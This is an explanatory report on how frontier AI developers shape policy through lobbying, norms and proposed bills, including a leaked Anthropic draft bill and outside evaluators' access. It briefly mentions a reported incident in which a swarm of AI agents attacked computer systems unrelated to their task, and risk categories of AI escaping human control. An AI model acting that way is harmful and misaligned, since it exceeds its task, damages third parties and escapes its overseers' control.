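# How AI Developers Shape Policy and Expectations, and How Their Claims Compare with Independent Safety Assessment

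## What are corporate advocacy, norm-setting and independent safety assessment?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI. The cutoff for "most capable" is a matter of convention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside inspection of these companies, sets it at systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. The paper also counts a company that significantly extends someone else's frontier model, but not one that only builds a product on it. A firm that sells hospitals a note-taking service running on an OpenAI model is thus a customer rather than a developer. Developers control what their models can do and hold most of the information about how the models behave. Governments, buyers and the public have to make their own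 decisions with much less information, a good part of which comes from the developers.

### Messages to governments, industries and buyers

Advocacy is a company's effort to influence law or policy. It includes published proposals, lobbying (direct contact with lawmakers and officials), written comments to agencies considering a rule, and political spending. In the United States, some political money goes through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

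Developers also tell organizations in particular industries, such as hospitals, schools and banks, what AI can do for their work and how to introduce it. These messages can shape what people in an industry regard as ordinary practice without mentioning policy. For example, people who follow a vendor's guide to introducing an AI assistant on a hospital ward have already accepted that the ward should have one.

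A customer success story is a vendor's published account of a client's good results with its product. Its main weakness is a selection effect, the distortion that arises when someone chooses which cases to show based on their results. If a vendor with a thousand clients writes up the twenty happiest, every story may be accurate, but a reader still learns almost nothing about the typical client.

### How a norm binds without a law

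A norm is a shared expectation about how developers or users of AI should behave, whether or not a law requires it. Norm-setting means turning one's own practice or preference into such an expectation. Companies that ignore a norm risk harming their reputation and losing the cooperation of others, rather than being fined.

On September 29, 2026, five frontier developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). The signatories promised, among other things, to work with outside evaluators. Two weeks later, Anthropic mentioned that promise in *An update on independent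 evaluators* (2026) and announced that evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that assesses the most capable AI models, were starting to get nearly the same access as its own staff. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors and presented the agreements as its way of honoring the accord.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes OpenAI's new agreements because nobody was forcing the company to act, but objects that they fall short of an earlier pledge. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had matched Anthropic's pledge to admit evaluators with employee-level access. Both companies made their pledges before signing the accord, so it is hard to tell how much the accord itself contributed. The earlier exchange is arguably the better example of norm-setting, because one company announced a practice, its rival promised the same, and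 a critic then held the rival to its promise.

Such norms can also come before laws. Brundage and colleagues describe early norms about access, evaluation and disclosure as "soft law" that shapes what formal oversight can later require. A developer that sets a norm early may raise the standard for everyone, or fix it at a level that suits its own business.

### Regulatory capture

Critics often describe policies that suit AI companies as regulatory capture. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and was caused by industry influence on policymakers. Under this definition, a developer that persuades an agency to adopt a sound safety test has influenced policy, but the result is not capture. Nor is it capture when a legislature writes a bad law without industry influence, even if some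 company profits from it.

The bad outcome can be a rule that is too strict. In the classic account, which goes back to the economist George Stigler in 1971, established firms welcome burdensome requirements such as licensing because they keep out new competitors. Later writers extended the idea to weak, missing and unenforced rules. Wei and colleagues also list poor federal policies that preempt, or displace, state policies on the same matter. A developer that asks for licensing and one that asks for no rules can therefore face the same accusation, and the same two conditions apply to both.

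The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and David Moss of Harvard Business School define regulatory capture more strictly. Under their definition, which appears in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, industry must by its own intent and action turn regulation away from the public interest "consistently or repeatedly," so a single bad rule would not qualify. This definition is difficult to apply to AI because a pattern takes time to emerge and AI rules are still new.

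Even the two-condition test is demanding, because people disagree about what the public interest is. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts in early 2024, who named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Most of them did not think that industry had captured US policy at that point. Carpenter, in ProMarket, suggests using the public interest as Congress has written it into statutes. That standard works when an agency departs from its statute, but it is less useful where Congress has not legislated or where the complaint is that industry shaped the statute itself.

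Proving that industry pressure caused an agency's decisions is harder still. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a newspaper columnist called the US offshore-drilling regulator a rubber stamp for BP. Carpenter and Moss cite this among several accusations that they consider perhaps quite plausible. The spill clearly harmed the public, but to establish capture, one would also have to show that the agency was lax because of pressure from the oil industry and not, for example, a shortage of staff. Carpenter and Moss observe that most people who allege capture do not rigorously try to show this. A match between a rule and a company's wishes does not prove capture either, as Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) note in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, drawing on Carpenter, because the agency might have chosen the same rule anyway.

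Some researchers use the word "capture" more broadly. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) list 27 mechanisms of capture, from the framing of public debate to contentious readings of antitrust and privacy law, and identify 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They think policymakers should treat the situation as an emergency, but they state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. The 249 instances are reported tactics, which may not have succeeded.

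### Why regulators need what companies know

Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as inevitable and desirable, because it gives regulators technical expertise and a view of what companies are doing. Only the developer knows in detail how it trained a model and what its internal tests found. As Brundage and colleagues point out, it may also use some systems only in-house. Testing its public products would not reveal how those systems behave. A regulator that refused to hear from developers would lack much of this information when writing rules. Former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency seem to have taken a similar view of their own field. In a survey of 115 of them, which Tran and colleagues cite, respondents valued public comments that contained data and technical recommendations.

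The same dependence is a weakness. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) identifies rapid innovation, concentrated resources and an information gap between industry and regulator as conditions that make regulatory capture more likely, and AI has all of them. To test whether companies swamp agencies with technical material, Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 comments on 40 AI-related federal rule proposals and requests for information. They found that businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, after accounting for comment length. This counts against the idea that public comments alone give industry control of the information, but the study does not cover private meetings, which leave no such public record.

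### Who does the testing

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterizes an AI system or the organization behind it, and "verification" for checking whether a specific claim is true. An assessment involves either or both. An audit is a systematic assessment in which a qualified party examines an organization's records, technology and claims to give others some assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organization meets a standard.

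Developers test their own models, and their staff have the best access to them. But these staff also work for a company that wants to release the product. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule.

A developer may also commission an independent assessor, an outside body that examines its models or safety claims and reaches its own conclusion. How independent the assessor is depends on its access, its funding and its right to publish. The two sides usually set these terms in a contract that the public does not see, and Brundage and colleagues found that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Developers can also engage in evaluator shopping, picking the assessor they expect to demand the least or judge most leniently. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how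 evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators amid doubts about the field's science and independence. Other outsiders test models without a commission, but most have only an ordinary user's access.

Governments can run assessments or require them. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then addressed. A public body does not need the developer's money, but it may still need the developer's consent, since participation in outside assessment was voluntary when Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field at the end of 2025. A legal requirement removes that choice, whether officials or private auditors do the assessment. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, as in financial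 auditing, because they doubt that most governments can recruit enough specialists and keep pace with the technology.

Developers disclose much of their safety information in a few types of document. A safety framework sets out a developer's rules for testing its models for severe risks and deciding what to do about them. A system card accompanies a model and reports its tests, capabilities and limits. A risk report is a developer's periodic argument about how much danger its models pose with safeguards in place. The developer writes all of these documents, though outsiders may contribute. System cards vary widely in how they describe outside testing, and some do not name the testers. A reader can accept a risk report's conclusion but dispute a step in its argument. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from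 Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Four questions to ask of a claim

For any document, it helps to ask who is speaking and who chose the evidence. A client's praise on a vendor's website is still the vendor's message, because the vendor decided to publish it. An honest outsider who sees only the evidence a company provides can still reach the wrong conclusion.

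It also matters who may publish a bad result. If nobody outside the company can, the absence of published bad results is weak evidence that there are none. The last question is what happens if the claim is false. Nobody can be held to account for a false claim unless someone can detect that it is false, and *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies do not generally make structured claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. A claim with poor answers to these questions may still be true, but it needs more confirmation from other sources.

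The table gives typical answers for a policy paper, a customer story and a system card. Its answers for the outside review come from a real example, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which METR published in October.

| Claim | Who speaks? | Who chose the evidence? | Who may publish a bad result? | What happens if the claim is false? |
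|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy paper | The developer | The developer | The developer; critics can reply from public evidence | Lost credibility at most, as a rule; forecasts of a law's effects are hard to disprove |
| Customer story | The vendor, often quoting the client | The vendor, with the client's agreement | The client, if its contract allows; the vendor has no reason to | The buyer may complain, and advertising law may apply |
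| System card | The developer | The developer, including which outside tests to mention | The developer; outside testers as far as their contracts allow | Embarrassment if outsiders find out; penalties only where a disclosure law applies |
| Outside review by Jurkovic and colleagues | METR | Anthropic, whose risk report was the only basis for the review | METR, subject to Anthropic's right to veto or redact | METR loses credibility; Anthropic may have to answer for errors in its own report |

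Anthropic did not use its veto and redacted nothing in that review. The terms were different for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR received extensive non-public data and had the right to disclose that there were redactions. It could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help competitors move faster.

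## What do AI developers ask governments to do, in public and in private?

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have published proposals for how governments should treat the most capable AI models. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) compared the five companies' main policy statements in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*. They consider the most consequential disagreement to be whether to slow or stop frontier development. All five companies accept some role for government, but only some would let it keep a model off the market.

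In the table below, the rows for Anthropic and OpenAI draw mainly on Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) and OpenAI's public policy agenda. The other rows follow Pielemeier and colleagues. Microsoft's document dates from 2023, so it might ask for something different today. CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

| Company | Who tests models? | Could anyone block a release? | What outside audit? | Should federal law displace state law? |
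|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The developer and at least one outside evaluator; ideally also a government agency, once one has the capacity | Yes, an agency or a court, within limits | A qualified evaluator publishes a review of the developer's risk report | Only if the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's proposal, and then narrowly |
| OpenAI | CAISI | Not addressed | Independent assessors, in a system that CAISI would create | Yes, for the same frontier safety risks, once a comprehensive federal framework exists |
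| Google | The developer, which certifies its own model to a new industry-funded body | No discretionary government power to block | A yearly audit by an established firm, at first of whether the company followed its own process | No explicit position |
| Microsoft (2023) | Outside testers, as part of licensing | Yes, a regulator could withhold a license | None separate from licensing | No position listed |
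| Meta | The government, which could examine partly trained models | No | None mentioned | No position listed |

The government's power to test AI models is much less useful if it can't also block their release. If CAISI found that a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the developer would face heavy pressure to withhold the model, but OpenAI's proposals leave open whether an official could order the developer to do so.

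### Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework

Anthropic's framework is the most detailed of the five. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A small company would therefore be exempt even if it trained a very large model. Anthropic concedes that dangerous models may come to need less computing power, and suggests that lawmakers could later add a threshold based on capabilities. An agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

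These thresholds are evidence against the kind of regulatory capture that shuts out newcomers, because the rules would apply to Anthropic and its largest rivals. Anthropic could still gain from a law that required what it already does, because its rivals would have to change more.

The framework covers four categories of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI systems that escape human control, and AI that automates research and development. It includes automated research because that could speed up the other three. Covered developers would test for the four risks, publish the results, hire an outside evaluator and report serious incidents to the government within 15 days. Penalties would rise with a company's global revenue. Anthropic would leave matters such as child safety and consumer protection to the states.

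Anthropic recommends these duties outright. It is more tentative about blocking, where it lists "possible approaches" that lawmakers can mix and match. In the main one, an agency would read the developer's reports and the outside evaluations and look for any of four violations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was not disinterested or qualified enough.
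- The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the work properly.
- The developer's own assessment or the outside evaluation found that its models pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer corrects the violation, or, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. Most of the listed violations are procedural, so the agency could delay a release because nobody had checked the model properly, without proving that the model was dangerous.

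Anthropic also lists ways to keep the agency from abusing this power. Lawmakers could make the agency sue for every remedy instead of imposing one itself, with temporary orders or a faster lawsuit when a catastrophe is imminent. They could require it to treat equally capable models alike, and they could let developers challenge its remedies in expedited court review. They could also forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk, so that it could act only on the listed violations. Under that rule, officials who thought a model was dangerous could not act if the developer and a properly qualified evaluator both judged the risk acceptable.

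Anthropic used firmer language when it presented these ideas to a wider audience. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarizes the framework, asked for an authority to block or deter dangerous models, one that would go beyond current law and "existing proposals in Congress." Chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in June that the release of models that fail high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed," according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). That statement leaves out the framework's range of options for blocking and its suggestion that lawmakers could start with a lighter one.

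### OpenAI and "reverse federalism"

Eight days before Anthropic released its framework, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law. OpenAI argued that representative government, rather than private companies alone, should decide how society manages frontier risks. It wants Congress to make CAISI the main federal institution for frontier AI safety and to require it to evaluate the most capable models. CAISI would also monitor progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors.

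Some observers welcome the lack of a blocking power. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who found the plan reasonable. Ball argued that if a civilian agency does the testing and keeps it mostly unclassified, the tests will not turn into a licensing regime.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI for specifying the preemption of state laws far more fully than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessor institutions on which the rest of its plan depends. This matters because OpenAI would displace state laws once a comprehensive federal framework is "in place." The states would keep their laws for years if that means a working system of tests and assessors, but if passing a statute is enough, they could lose them before CAISI had settled what to measure.

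Until Congress acts, OpenAI works through the states. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, calls this approach "reverse federalism." The aim, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026), is for large, powerful states to adopt similar rules, which then become a national standard in practice. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) named California, New York and Illinois as states building such a baseline. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, OpenAI thinks every state law should require a public safety framework, incident reporting and independent audits. It would reserve national security and highly technical review for the federal government and let the states lead on child safety, energy and education.

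In September, Lehane (2026) called in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, and promised continued support for state bills in the meantime. Under this strategy, states would write similar laws, Congress would adopt the common version, and the states would then lose the power to go further on the same risks. Whoever shapes the early state laws would therefore have much influence over the federal law, and Axios reports that OpenAI has already influenced those of California and New York.

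### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google proposes a new body, the Federal AI Regulation Organization (FARO), which the industry would fund and the government would supervise, much as US stockbrokers pay for a self-regulatory organization that a federal agency oversees. Before releasing a "significantly more capable" model, a developer would certify to FARO that it had met the requirements. Pielemeier and colleagues note that Google frames this as certification, not as a government power to block releases at its discretion.

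Companies that pay for their own regulator can give it specialists and money that Congress might not. They may also expect something in return, so the government's supervision matters a great deal. In the audits Google suggests, auditors would at first check only whether a company had followed its own stated process, so a company with a weak process could pass every year. But auditors can already do this kind of check, whereas there is much less agreement on how to measure whether a model is safe.

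In 2023, Microsoft proposed a regulator that would license the most capable models and the data centers that train them. It also wanted developers to notify the government before large training runs, and it asked for "safety brakes" that would let operators of critical infrastructure disengage a misbehaving AI system. Licensing is the strongest control in any of the five proposals, because a company would need permission before releasing one of these models.

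Meta rejects review before release. In his essay "The Future Is for Everyone," its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that the United States could lose its lead if a release were delayed "even by a month." Meta would instead give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. Officials would learn about a model earlier than if they tested the finished version. But a partly trained model can lack abilities that the final one has, and Meta offers officials no way to act on what they find. The essay doesn't mention external audits, although Meta signed the White House accord in September, which includes a promise to work with outside evaluators.

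### Proposals to slow down together

By September 2026, Amodei no longer thought testing and disclosure were enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up AI development. Another was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task.

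Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as possible. Anthropic took the first step at once by pledging to give evaluators this access, but it could not take the other two alone. Amodei acknowledged that some coordination between companies is legally difficult and needs government support. Competitors who agree to delay their products normally risk breaking antitrust law.

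A standards body could organize such an agreement. Pielemeier and colleagues list, among Anthropic's positions, global coordination around a standards-setting body that could control the pausing or slowing of releases. That body would deal with how fast the whole industry should move, whereas Google's FARO would receive a company's assurance that a particular model was ready. A company that dislikes government control could therefore support FARO without agreeing to slow down.

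### The leaked draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill. Three people cited by Politico said Anthropic representatives had quietly pitched it to lawmakers (Reuters, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, 2026). The leak gave outsiders a rare chance to compare a developer's public requests with the legal text it was showing to Congress.

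*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's main provisions. The government could block the release or use of a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to issue the order, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

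The court procedure drew some of the sharpest criticism. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, separate from any independent evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. It would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that the draft made him "viscerally angry." He pointed out that it did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model available.

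Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. They would need no license and could certify themselves. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the "least bothersome" audits at the lowest price. Anthropic had warned against this kind of evaluator shopping in June.

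The draft would preempt state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting for frontier models. Hashim names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws it would preempt. State laws on child safety and civil rights would remain in force. But the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that this would likely make it harder to get a court order restricting a frontier model.

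Commerce could not fix these weaknesses later, because under the draft it could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Any stronger rule would need a new act of Congress. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, argued that a law preempting many state safety laws should at least create a federal system that can evolve.

### How the draft compares with the FRONTIER Act

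Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in the House on July 23, 2026. The bill has five original cosponsors, including Republican Scott Franklin and Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The sponsors took it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would require risk-management frameworks, model cards, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size.

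Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act would both require third-party evaluators to assess companies for catastrophic risk, and both would override state laws on frontier AI but not those on child safety. Unlike Anthropic's draft, the FRONTIER Act has standards or licensing for evaluators and does not stop states from suspending a model. According to Stanciuc's summary of the criticism, Anthropic's draft would also make a dangerous model much harder to block.

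Anthropic's text was better in some respects. Hashim praised its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) also judged the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. But because the draft would displace so much state law, Mowshowitz did not think it clearly better than passing nothing.

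The FRONTIER Act has not become law. In October, Stanciuc still called it the main AI safety bill before Congress. It is unclear whether the House has moved it forward since.

### How the draft compares with the June framework

Much of the draft has a basis in positions Anthropic had already published. The June framework includes the option of requiring an agency to go to court. Anthropic had also proposed a definition of catastrophic risk in line with California's and accepted preemption in principle. Anyone who had read the whole framework, not just the statements about blocking dangerous models, would have expected some of the draft's limits.

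Other parts of the draft are harder to trace to the framework. In June, Anthropic suggested that an agency could act if an evaluator found catastrophic risk or lacked access, or if there was no evaluation. As Stanciuc and Hashim describe the October draft, the government would have to show an imminent danger of mass casualties or enormous damage, and an evaluator's finding of catastrophic risk would carry no special weight in court. Anthropic had also recommended standards for evaluators and suggested exploring licenses for them. It had said that agency rulemaking could keep guidance current as the technology changed.

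The largest gap concerns preemption. In June, Anthropic made preemption conditional on a federal regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures" in its framework. The bill did not meet that condition, because it had no standards for evaluators and its power to block would be very hard to use. By Anthropic's own test, Congress should not have displaced the state laws in exchange for this bill.

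### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that federal policymakers had wanted to see what the framework could look like as a bill, and that Anthropic had put its ideas into legislative language for a small number of congressional offices. He said the draft did not include everything Anthropic would like to see in law. Some ideas, such as Amodei's on pacing, were so new that the company did not know whether it could turn them into legal text.

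Cimino promised that a revised text would make its preemption terms clearer: states would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's capacity to shut down a model. Cimino also noted that the draft preserved liability under state common law and resolved ambiguities in favor of the states, both of which match the June framework. But some members of Congress have deep reservations about any AI bill that does not constrain regulation, and Cimino argued that Anthropic had to take their concerns seriously if it wanted to help a law pass.

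Cimino defended the role of the courts, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and a government could abuse it. Cimino compared this to workplace safety law, under which officials can ask a court to act quickly in an emergency. Mowshowitz objected that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterward. Mowshowitz wrote that the government had already done this with Anthropic's Fable 5 model, but in an ad hoc way that did lasting damage, and that a formal power that companies could quickly challenge in court would be better.

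Anthropic had copied the casualty threshold from California law, and Cimino agreed that it was probably time to reconsider it. California uses the threshold to decide which risks a company must assess and report. It can be fairly high for that purpose without much harm, since the company still has to look for those risks. Anthropic's proposal uses it to decide when the government may intervene, which rules out action against every smaller disaster.

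Amodei replied separately to Calvin, who had listed nine of Anthropic's recent actions, including the draft bill, and asked what kind of company it was. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the bill better and took responsibility for it. In Anthropic's defense, he pointed to decisions that had lost the company money or political favor, including its support for SB 53, strong safeguards against biological misuse, the delay of its Mythos model and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Many of these were real sacrifices and are evidence that Anthropic does not always follow its commercial interest, but they do not explain why the draft's provisions on evaluators were so weak.

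On November 30, Amodei (2026) set out a new public position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, naming five elements for federal legislation: risk assessments, tests and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI may take over its own development, and a slower pace across the frontier. He wrote that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*) and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He added that compliance with an AI law should not protect a company from liability. This position leaves less room for preemption than the June framework did, and much less than the October draft.

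The new proposals would require more of Anthropic than it now does voluntarily. The company waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, but Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, citing Reuters). This gap is easy to defend because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, while a law would slow them all. Anthropic also said that it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

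Some critics think even this is far too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wrote for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an international agreement. The group would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. It disagrees with Amodei about how hard the safety problem is, so better drafting of a bill would not settle the dispute.

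### Earlier gaps between public and private positions

OpenAI faced a similar charge in 2023. That May, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate hearing that the government should consider licensing the most powerful models. A month later, Time magazine published a paper that OpenAI had given to European officials in September 2022, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act. In it, OpenAI argued that a general-purpose system like its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself. A high-risk classification would have placed much heavier duties on OpenAI. The company told Time that it had commented at the policymakers' request, which is close to the explanation Cimino gave three years later.

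The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, since a company can support licenses for powerful future models and still oppose heavy obligations for an older, weaker one. OpenAI also released ChatGPT between the paper and the hearing, and may have changed its mind about what the technology required. Even so, senators who heard only the testimony would have had an incomplete idea of how OpenAI responded to an actual law.

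California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Anthropic asked legislators to narrow the state's power to act before any harm had occurred, arguing that safety standards were still immature. After the legislature amended the bill, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits likely outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter and argued for federal rules instead. Newsom vetoed it. The companies' letters were public, and they show that general support for regulation can shrink when companies respond to a specific bill. By June 2026, Anthropic had changed its position and proposed that an agency should be able to act before any harm occurs.

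OpenAI has also changed its position on state law. It now asks for mandatory rules where it once offered voluntary testing, though it has wanted federal rules to replace state rules throughout. In March 2025 the company proposed that developers who voluntarily let a federal institute review their models should get protection from state rules on frontier model security. Lehane told an interviewer that part of the incentive should be that "you don’t have to go through the state stuff" (Insurance Journal, 2025). That August, when California was considering SB 53, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it had signed up to a comparable federal or European arrangement. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, and Amodei has since claimed that the company argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. By July 2026 Lehane was praising California's law as part of a national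 baseline.

### Drafting, compromise or self-interest?

A company's bill can be weaker than its essay for innocent reasons. An essay can call for dangerous models to be blocked, but a bill has to specify the agency, evidence and court involved, and each choice narrows the idea. Lawmakers may also refuse to pass the ideal version, so a company might reasonably prefer a modest law this year to a better one that never passes, especially if it expects AI to become dangerous soon.

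The critics' explanation is that strong public statements earn trust, while the legal text determines what a company has to do. Mowshowitz adds that a draft can anchor lawmakers. If they start from an accommodating text from the company with the best reputation for safety, they may end up with a weaker law than they would have written themselves, even if the company would have accepted a stricter one. Hashim thinks that Anthropic's business interests won out over its safety concerns, but also sees the draft as the work of a company trying to protect itself after a capricious administration had targeted it.

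These explanations account for different parts of the draft. Fear of the administration could explain the court procedure, and a company can sincerely hold that fear while also benefiting from the result. Compromise could explain preemption, since the bipartisan FRONTIER Act contains it too. But that act also has standards or licensing for evaluators, so there is little reason to think Anthropic had to give those up to win votes from both parties. Hasty drafting could explain one or two loose clauses. It explains the whole draft less well, because the provisions on blocking, evaluators and future standards all made things easier for developers, and Anthropic announced its corrections only after the leak. However, a purely self-serving draft would have left out the stronger provisions on security and automated research, which would have burdened developers.

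Congress has not adopted the draft, so the episode is not a case of regulatory capture. It also does not show that Anthropic is less candid than its competitors. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI may have given lawmakers their own texts, but without a leak or a disclosure rule, outsiders cannot compare those texts with the companies' public statements.

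## How do developers press their case with lawmakers, voters and agencies?

Outsiders rarely see the text a company gives lawmakers, but US law makes much of the surrounding activity public. Companies report their lobbying spending, political committees report what they raise and spend, and agencies post most of the written comments they receive. These records are a fairly good guide to money but a poor one to what a company asked for. They contain almost nothing about how companies shape a debate before anyone drafts a bill, which is the kind of influence experts mention most often.

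### Registered lobbying

A company that wants to change a bill can send its own employees to Washington, hire a lobbying firm, or do both. The lobbyists meet members of Congress, their staff and agency officials, explain how the bill would affect the company, and often offer technical advice or alternative wording. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, the company files a quarterly report that lists its lobbyists, the issues they worked on, the chambers and agencies they contacted, and an estimate of what the work cost.

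The table gives these costs for the first half of 2026, in millions of dollars.

| Company | January–March | April–June |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 5.99 |
| Google | 2.9 | 3.57 |
| Microsoft | about 2.4 | 2.69 |
| Anthropic | 1.56 | 1.97 |
| Nvidia | 1.3 | 1.25 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Most of the first-quarter figures match Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and the second-quarter figures are from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Nvidia's first-quarter figure is from Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter rules on technology companies. Microsoft's is calculated from the 13% increase that The Next Web reports for the second quarter.

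In the third quarter, Meta again spent more on lobbying than any other Big Tech firm, at $5.9 million (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), put combined spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, up 23% from the second quarter and 61% from a year earlier. A 23% rise implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but the table's figures for these three companies add up to $4.42 million. The two counts evidently use different methods, so POGO's figures are more reliable for the trend than for the amount.

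Double counting can cause such differences. A company's own figure is meant to include what it paid outside firms, but those firms also file reports, so adding all the reports together counts their fees twice. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*, a public database, avoids this by using the larger of the two amounts for each organization and year. The treatment of outside firms might also explain why Tech Oversight gives $4.1 million for Google's parent company, Alphabet, in the first quarter, while Axios gives $2.9 million for Google.

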